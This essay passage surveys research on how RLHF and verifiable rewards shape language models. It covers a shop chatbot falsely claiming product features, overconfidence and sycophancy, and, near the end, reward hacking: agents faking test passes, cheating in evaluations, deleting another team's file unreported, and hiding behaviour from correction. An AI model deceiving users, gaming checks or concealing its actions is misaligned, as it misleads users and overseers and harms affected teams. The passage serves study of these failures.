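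Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, went back to the simulated shop from their work on hindsight feedback, where a chatbot can see a table of product features that the customer can't. They tested models before and after RLHF on immediate satisfaction. In a third of the 3,600 test scenarios, the table showed that the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted. In another third it showed that the item lacked the feature, and in the rest it had no information. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

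| What the table showed | Chatbot claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | Chatbot claimed the feature was there, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three cases were equally common, we can calculate what share of the chatbot's claims that an item had the feature were supported by the table. The share was 73% before RLHF and 39% afterwards, not much better than the 33% expected if the chatbot always claimed the feature was present. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

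The chatbot might have lost track of the facts, or it might have stopped reporting them. To distinguish the two, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about each statement and took the probability it gave to "true" as its internal belief. They then calculated:

index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and explicit claim|

An index of 0 means that the model's claims depend completely on its beliefs, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF mostly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, and did not make it much more confused about what was true. The measure of belief is imperfect because a multiple-choice question may draw out information differently from a sales conversation, but the conclusion fits the small internal changes that Du and colleagues found.

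As in the earlier work, the raters who gave immediate feedback could not see the table. The shop is a severe test because a false yes pleases the customer, so the size of the effect may not be typical of preference training.

### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) contains an early observation that further training can damage calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

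Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration in more than 650 tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If 35 of the 50 answers were Paris, the model's confidence was 70%. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but models with further training were often overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, the base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

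Their explanation is that the two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Next-token training pushes the model to lower that probability, because doing so would improve its predictions of the training text. Preference training doesn't reward this correction, and if raters share the model's mistakes, it can make the model more confident without making it more accurate.

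The formula for the best policy shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of 100 questions. It gives its favourite 60% each time, and the favourite is right on 60 of them. Raters prefer the model's favourite on every question, including the 40 it gets wrong, and its reward is 1 point higher. If β is 0.5, the odds of the favourite rise from 1.5 to 11.1:

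confidence after training = 11.1 / (11.1 + 1) = 92%

accuracy after training = 60%

Miscalibration can have causes other than human preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect good calibration after training on verifiable rewards either. Base models with no preference training also became miscalibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. They were too cautious, in that their most common answer was nearly always right but came up less often than that accuracy would justify.

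Other results on calibration conflict. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), DPO models had the worst calibration of those compared. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training improved the calibration of Qwen3 models at every size tested. Because that training included more than preferences, the Mistral comparison is better evidence about DPO, though it covers only one model family. The effect probably depends on the training recipe and on how researchers measure confidence.

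Some of the damage is also easy to repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that a Llama model had a calibration error of 25.2% on medical questions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Using a pretrained model as a guide reduced the error to 5.4%. The repair needed no labelled answers to the medical questions, which suggests that pretrained models still hold useful information about how uncertain an answer is.

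A chatbot's confidence in an answer may also rise because the answer is its own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. This resembles Ortega and colleagues' prize-and-frog example, in which a model wrongly treats its own choice as evidence.

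### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced sycophancy to the reward. They took factual questions and added a false suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing replies had the higher average score.

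The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others. The same method could therefore push a model towards the truth or away from it, depending on the reward.

A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised version, which is surprising if reward models favour correction on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues' formula offers a possible explanation. If p is the model's initial chance of agreeing with the user, then:

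change in the chance of agreeing = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over replies that agree with the user, M_correct is the average over replies that correct the user, and Z is the average over all replies. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model already corrects the user almost every time, so there is little room for improvement on those prompts.

In an invented example, the model starts out agreeing half the time on 35% of prompts, where agreement earns 1 extra point. On the other 65%, it starts out agreeing only 10% of the time, and correction earns the extra point. With β at 0.5, training raises agreement from 50% to 88% on the first group and lowers it from 10% to 1.5% on the second. Overall agreement rises from 24% to 32%, although the truthful answer earns more reward on nearly two-thirds of the prompts.

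Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, but they have not tested this. Something like the first reason may have contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

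They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on agreeing replies when the user is wrong. If every agreeing reply scored exactly 1 point more than every correcting one, the penalty would be 1 point. To apply the penalty, developers need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

### Asking before answering

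A chatbot that asks which rope the castaway means is checking that they understand each other. The user's answers to such questions can also supply facts that only the user knows. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested how often models check or signal understanding, using human conversations from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had a model write its own reply. A classifier then counted follow-up questions, requests for clarification and simple acknowledgements such as "I see".

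The models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of these. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the emotional support or persuasion conversations. It also tended to ask questions at different points than the human experts did.

To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it at ten points during each stage. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on how well the model's timing matched people's, but during DPO the match got steadily worse for all three kinds of reply. A likely reason is that 18.4% of the rejected answers in the DPO comparisons contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones.

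Those comparisons were synthetic, but Llama models trained on human feedback showed a similar decline. Their measured agreement with people fell by 39% with PPO and 42.5% with DPO. Asking fewer questions was only part of the effect. In the emotional support conversations, the final Mistral model asked fewer follow-up questions than its supervised version but gave more acknowledgements, often in different places from people. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its rate of follow-ups from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, but improved their timing only a little.

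This complicates the first half of Reynolds's prediction. Preference training may make a single reply more pleasing while making the model worse at longer conversations. A rater who compares two replies will often prefer the one that gives an answer over the one that asks a question, even if the question would have led to better advice two turns later. The models are from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but judging one reply at a time has the same problem whatever the model's age.

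### Words for sights and movements

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the psychologist Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of words with people's, including ratings of how strongly a word involves each sense or part of the body. The models' ratings matched people's best on properties that do not involve the body, less well on sensory properties and worst on movement. Models also trained on images matched people more closely on visual properties.

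Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this kind of comparison as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses. It can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the study compared finished systems with one another, not one system before and after preference training, and the systems with image training also differed from the others in other ways. To separate the effects of image training and preference training, researchers would need four versions of the same model, with and without image training, each before and after preference training.

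Human ratings about the body can improve a model's answers about the body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes work by Wu and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on some such ratings and substantially improved their performance. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers seldom concern how strongly "kick" involves the leg, and even ratings that do would not give a model sensorimotor grounding.

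### The method or the check

Preference training can use factual correctness, rather than raters' preferences, to label answers. *PretrainRL* (2026) uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the true answer as the preferred one in each pair and samples from the model as the rejected ones.

The earlier example of 100 questions shows how much the label can matter. If the starting model, β and the 1-point reward stay the same but the correct answer always gets the reward, its probability rises from 60% to 92% on the 60 questions the model was getting right, and from 40% to 83% on the other 40. The model's most likely answer is now right on all 100 questions instead of 60, although this doesn't guarantee right answers to questions outside the training data.

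*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar idea to confidence. The model writes an answer as separate claims, with a confidence level for each. Developers then lower the confidence for false claims, raise it for true ones, and train the model to prefer the corrected version. The two versions make the same claims and differ only in confidence. Rewarding calibration directly with GRPO gave a weaker signal, because two sampled answers usually differ much more in what they claim than in how well they are calibrated.

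The preference method helps here because a matched pair can isolate one fault in a long answer, but it would teach overconfidence just as efficiently if the labels were reversed. Experiments that kept the training method and changed what the reward depended on are better evidence that accuracy comes from the check. Correctness improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded it instead of apparent correctness. Liang and colleagues let the same simulated judge see the outcome of a purchase, and the chatbot became more honest.

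Neither experiment tested the arrangement developers could most easily adopt, in which human raters have reliable sources beside them as they compare ordinary answers. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same pairs of answers, give only one group the sources, and train a model on each group's choices. The raters with sources would also have to use them, and they might not, since Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often rewarded broken links.

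## Language models trained on what their actions bring about

Even with reliable sources, raters would still be judging text. Developers can instead reward a model for the results of its actions, if something other than a reader responds to what the model does. For example, a compiler responds to a program, a website responds to a click, and a cup moves when a robot's gripper pushes it. The table compares RLHF with five kinds of training that use such responses.

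| Training | What the model does | What comes back | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Writes an answer | A score | A prediction of raters' choices |
| Mathematics with known answers | Writes a solution | A score | A comparison with the correct answer |
| Programming with tests | Writes a program | A score, or error messages it can use to try again | Whether the program passes |
| Proofs in a proof checker | Proposes a step | What remains to be proved, or an error | Whether the proof is complete |
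| Tasks on a website | Clicks, types or searches | A new page | Whether the task is done, if anything can check |
| Robot practice | Moves an arm | New camera images and joint positions | Whether the task succeeded |

### Answers that a program can check

The best-known examples of training on verifiable rewards are the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its precursor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the precursor earned one reward for a correct answer and another, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between set markers. For competition programming problems, a compiler ran each program on prepared test cases. The developers did not use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, which was Karpathy's worry about RLHF.

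The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose that 4 out of 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each answer's advantage over the group is:

right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, so it can find methods that no person wrote down. But if all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

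In its simplest form, this training is still a bandit problem, like standard RLHF. Mathematics may not meet even the third condition of interaction, because comparing an answer with a stored one is more like marking an exam from an answer key than observing what the answer does. A program, however, does have effects when it runs. The main change from RLHF is that a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward, which can happen with very little interaction.

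AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, interacts more. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After each step, Lean returns either an error or the statements that remain to be proved, so what AlphaProof faces next depends on the step it just took. It receives a reward for completing the proof. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with Lean.

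A coding agent can work similarly by running its program, reading the error message and changing the code. This meets all three conditions if the reward depends on what the finished program does.

### A language model in a text world

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) reports an early direct test of whether a language model benefits from acting in an environment. The model acted in a simulated room of objects, which was described to it in words. It had to go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another or find the right key for a door. It could turn left or right, go forward, pick up, drop or toggle (which operates doors).

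At each step, the prompt contained the goal, the possible commands, the last three observations and the last two actions. The model could choose only from these commands. For each command, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. They then rescaled the results to add up to 1 and drew a command at random from that distribution. The simulator computed the next observation and gave a reward for reaching the goal.

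The learning algorithm was PPO, as in classic RLHF. Carta and colleagues point out that their reward came from the environment instead of a learned reward model. They also note that the next state followed rules that the language model did not know, whereas in RLHF the next state is the old text plus a token. They regard both set-ups as applications of the same general method.

The model, Flan-T5, had 780 million parameters. In a room with eight irrelevant objects, it succeeded in 80% of episodes after 250,000 steps of practice and in about 90% after 600,000. A version without the pretrained network still succeeded in fewer than 20% after 1.5 million steps. Practice therefore worked quickly only because the model had already learned a lot from text.

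The researchers then changed the names of the objects in the room. Names that had not come up in practice, such as "tree", did not hurt the model's performance, and invented names such as "faze dax" lowered its success by only 13%. This is good evidence that the model had learned how positions and movements work, not just how to reach particular objects.

Other changes were much more damaging. Replacing each command with a synonym, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", cut success by 87%, to 12%, which was still better than Flan-T5's 1% without practice. In French, the practised model found the right object only 2% of the time, while an agent choosing at random succeeded 30% of the time. This suggests that the model was still following learned patterns that no longer suited the situation. When the task was to pick up two objects in order, the practised model succeeded only 12% of the time,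 compared with 7% without practice.

Carta and colleagues use the term functional grounding for what a model gains from practice, meaning that its internal processing matches how an environment behaves well enough to predict and control that environment. Their results suggest that this grounding can be tied quite closely to the words used during practice. By contrast, a person who had learned to walk around a room could still do so if someone worded the directions differently.

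The comparison with imitation used only the task of going to an object. One model practised for 400,000 steps. Two others learned to copy 400,000 recorded moves, one from a program that always succeeded and the other from the model that had practised.

| Training | Success with familiar words | Success with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Own practice | 82% | 74% |
| Copying a program that always succeeded | 73% | 63% |
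| Copying the model that had practised | 69% | 70% |

Practice gave the best results, even though one of the imitators had a perfect teacher, probably because a perfect teacher never makes mistakes and so its records don't show how to recover from one. But the advantage is modest, given margins of error of 7 or 8 percentage points either way on the imitators' scores. Carta and colleagues also conclude that practice made the model less sensitive to invented words, but the evidence is weak because invented words did not affect the model that copied the practised one.

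### Learning from the next page

Rewards are harder to obtain on real websites. A form may appear to go through even though the agent entered the wrong date, and the site may show no error. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent could learn from the consequences of its actions without any reward.

They started with records of experts doing a task. In each situation in the records, the model proposed several actions that differed from the expert's. The researchers carried these out and recorded what followed, such as a new page or an error message. They used the results in two ways:

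- In implicit world modelling, the model learned to predict what would follow each action, and then learned to copy the expert.
- In self-reflection, the model compared the result of its own action with the result of the expert's and wrote an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trained on the explanation together with the expert's action.

For example, in a shopping task with a 20-dollar limit, an expert might click on a 15-dollar blue shirt while the model proposes a 30-dollar red one. The explanation would be that the red shirt is the right colour but costs too much.

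Implicit world modelling uses the same objective as pretraining:

loss = −log p(next state | current state, action)

Sutton's complaint about pretraining was that a model's predictions have no influence on the tokens being predicted. That is still true when a model is trained on what its actions bring about, but its actions now affect which text comes next.

Both methods did better than imitation alone in all eight environments and for all three models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. For the largest of these models, Zhang and colleagues also tried two other ways of improving on imitation, with these success rates in a simulated online shop and in household tasks described in text:

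| Training | Shop | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation with explanations that ignore the alternatives and their results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| DPO, with the expert's action preferred to the model's | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Predicting the results of actions | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| Explaining the results of actions | 58.2% | 85.2% |

Explanations helped when the model had seen what each action led to, but otherwise they did harm, probably because the model made up reasons.

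DPO used the same alternative actions, but its labels only marked the expert's action as better. A choice between two actions carries at most one bit of information, whereas the page that follows an action can contain hundreds of elements. DPO training was also unstable and collapsed within tens of steps. The table gives its best results before the collapse. These results don't show how training on human raters' choices would have compared, because the labels always favoured the expert's action, even if the model's action would also have worked.

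In this training, the model sees what its actions lead to but gets no reward, whereas RLHF gives it only a reward. The expert still sets the standard for a good action, so the expert's demonstrations, rather than a rater's judgments, limit what the model can learn. The model also proposes its actions before this training begins, so the record of them matches its behaviour less well as it improves.

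Where a reward was available, Zhang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, using GRPO with the same settings for every model. Models that had first learned from the results of their actions consistently outperformed those that had only imitated experts. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone, without any expert records, did worst in all three environments tested. As in Carta and colleagues' experiment, learning from consequences worked best when people had already supplied a good starting point.

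### Whose movements a robot learns from

A model that controls a robot seems to be the clearest case of learning from consequences, because its actions move physical objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series as examples of models whose training connects perception, action and success. Developers train them on images, language, the robot's bodily state, recorded movements and task descriptions.

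However, a robot model that learns from recorded movements can be like the passive kitten. If a person steers the arm during the recording and the model learns to copy the movements, the model has not acted. The consequences affect its training only indirectly, because developers will usually keep the recordings in which the cup reached the shelf. If they then let the robot try for itself and reward it when the cup gets there, all three conditions hold. The cup falls if the robot grips it badly, regardless of how anyone judges the grip.

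Preference training can also be applied to robots without adding any interaction. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) worked with a model for a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table. One part turns a general instruction, such as lining up all the blocks, into a small step described in words, and another turns that step into a movement.

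The researchers had the model produce several descriptions with matching movements for the same scene. A separate network scored how well the words, movement and camera image fitted together. The researchers then used the best and worst combinations as a preference pair to train the part of the model that writes the descriptions. After this training, the model's movements were comparable to those of a model with full supervised fine-tuning.

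The network's score is a judgement made before any block moves. The network learned to make it from people's descriptions of recorded movements. This training could help a robot describe what it is about to do, which was the aim, but it can't teach the robot that a push it expected to work will miss the block.

### Whether a proof checker is part of the world

A proof checker counts as an environment, even though it only compares symbols with rules, because the learner does not control how it responds. Unless it has a bug, it rejects a false step however confidently the step is written. A sandbox, an isolated computer on which an agent can run programs, is an environment for the same reason. The programs actually run and can crash, even though the files may belong to an imaginary company.

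These environments lack breadth. Lean can determine whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but not whether somebody translated the original problem into Lean correctly. If the translation leaves out a condition, the checker may accept a proof of something trivial. A test suite checks only the cases its writers included. In Reynolds's terms, a model with a proof checker can have corrective control over its proofs but not over its advice about sleep.

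Within that narrow range, a model can go beyond what any human judge already knew, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, as long as something else can check the result. Suppose a model working with Lean proved a conjecture that mathematicians had tried to settle for decades. No rater could have rewarded the proof by recognising a familiar answer, but Lean could check every step.

### Passing the test without doing the task

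Grounded rewards partly correct the faults of rewards based on approval. Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when their reward depended on correctness. But a model can pass a test without doing what the test's designers wanted, just as it can win a rater's approval without doing so. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

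The formula for the best policy shows why training can make this common. Suppose that a model solves a hard programming problem properly in 1% of its attempts. In another 5% it writes code that recognises the visible tests and returns the expected outputs, and in the remaining 94% it fails. (These figures are invented.) If passing earns 1, failing earns 0 and β is 0.2, training multiplies the probability of each passing attempt by e⁵, or 148, before rescaling:

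proper solutions = 1.48 / (1.48 + 7.42 + 0.94) = 15%

code that recognises the tests = 7.42 / (1.48 + 7.42 + 0.94) = 75%

The pass rate rises from 6% to about 90%, but five out of six passes still come from fake solutions. If hidden tests caught every fake solution, by the same calculation the model would produce proper solutions 60% of the time and fake ones 2%. The result depends on what the check can detect, as it does with human raters.

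Tests published in late 2026 found large differences in how often models cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents do so in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

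In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. A reward for free space would have been perfectly grounded, since the deletion really did free the space, but it would have left out the consequence that mattered most to the other team.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar problems, reporting cheating in all of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs each. According to CyberScoop, when users challenged the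 models, the models described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents that saw a cheat labelled as rejected also copied it.

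These studies tested finished models, so they can't show how much of the cheating came from training on verifiable rewards. CyberScoop reports that the British researchers found no link between cheating and capability, and that they suspect training and alignment methods. Some models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, which is encouraging because it suggests that very capable agents need not cheat often.

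Cheating is difficult to measure because, as Efroni notes, the measurement usually relies on people or language models to inspect what an agent did, and both can be unreliable. He instead plants loopholes in the tasks, designed so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This makes the measurement more dependable for the planted loopholes, though an agent may also find others.

### Who chooses the goal

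Even if no agent could fake its reward, the question of what to reward would remain. Silver and Sutton propose that a network combine measurements into a reward for the user's goal. This works only if some combination of those measurements rewards what the user wants.

Suppose the sleep assistant's reward combines hours of sleep, resting heart rate and the user's rating. A far more capable assistant that could act on the user's life might increase the hours with sedatives and the rating with flattery or pressure. Giving more weight to one measurement would make some of these strategies less rewarding and others more rewarding, but would not rule them all out. Rewarding only tonight's results would limit the harm, but would also prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton hope for.

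Developers often deal with such problems by changing the reward when they notice the bad behaviour, as Cursor did when its coding agent started putting off risky edits. This is reasonable for a coding agent whose faults show up in the statistics, but it would be much less reliable for a system that could anticipate the correction and hide the behaviour.

A learner may also come to pursue something other than its reward. When it plans, it relies on its own estimates of which outcomes are good, and these can be wrong in situations that training didn't cover. Many people, for example, refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be intensely rewarding. This mismatch is good for them, but a similar one could be a problem for a developer who relies on reward to control a system's behaviour.

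A suitable reward may still be possible, and the worst cases concern systems with much more power over people than a chatbot has. But even when a reward measures consequences, people choose which consequences are worth having when they select the problems, write the tests and decide what counts as finishing a task. They usually make these choices before the model acts, as a rater does, but the test then applies to what the program actually did.

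DeepSeek-R1's training also reintroduced human preferences directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained the full model in alternating stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last stage. Rule-based checks, which can verify that a solution is correct but not that people can follow it, stayed in place for reasoning tasks.

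The sleep assistant would also need both kinds of judgement. A wristband could record how long each user slept after following a tip, but someone would have to decide whether eight hours of broken sleep is better than six hours of sound sleep.
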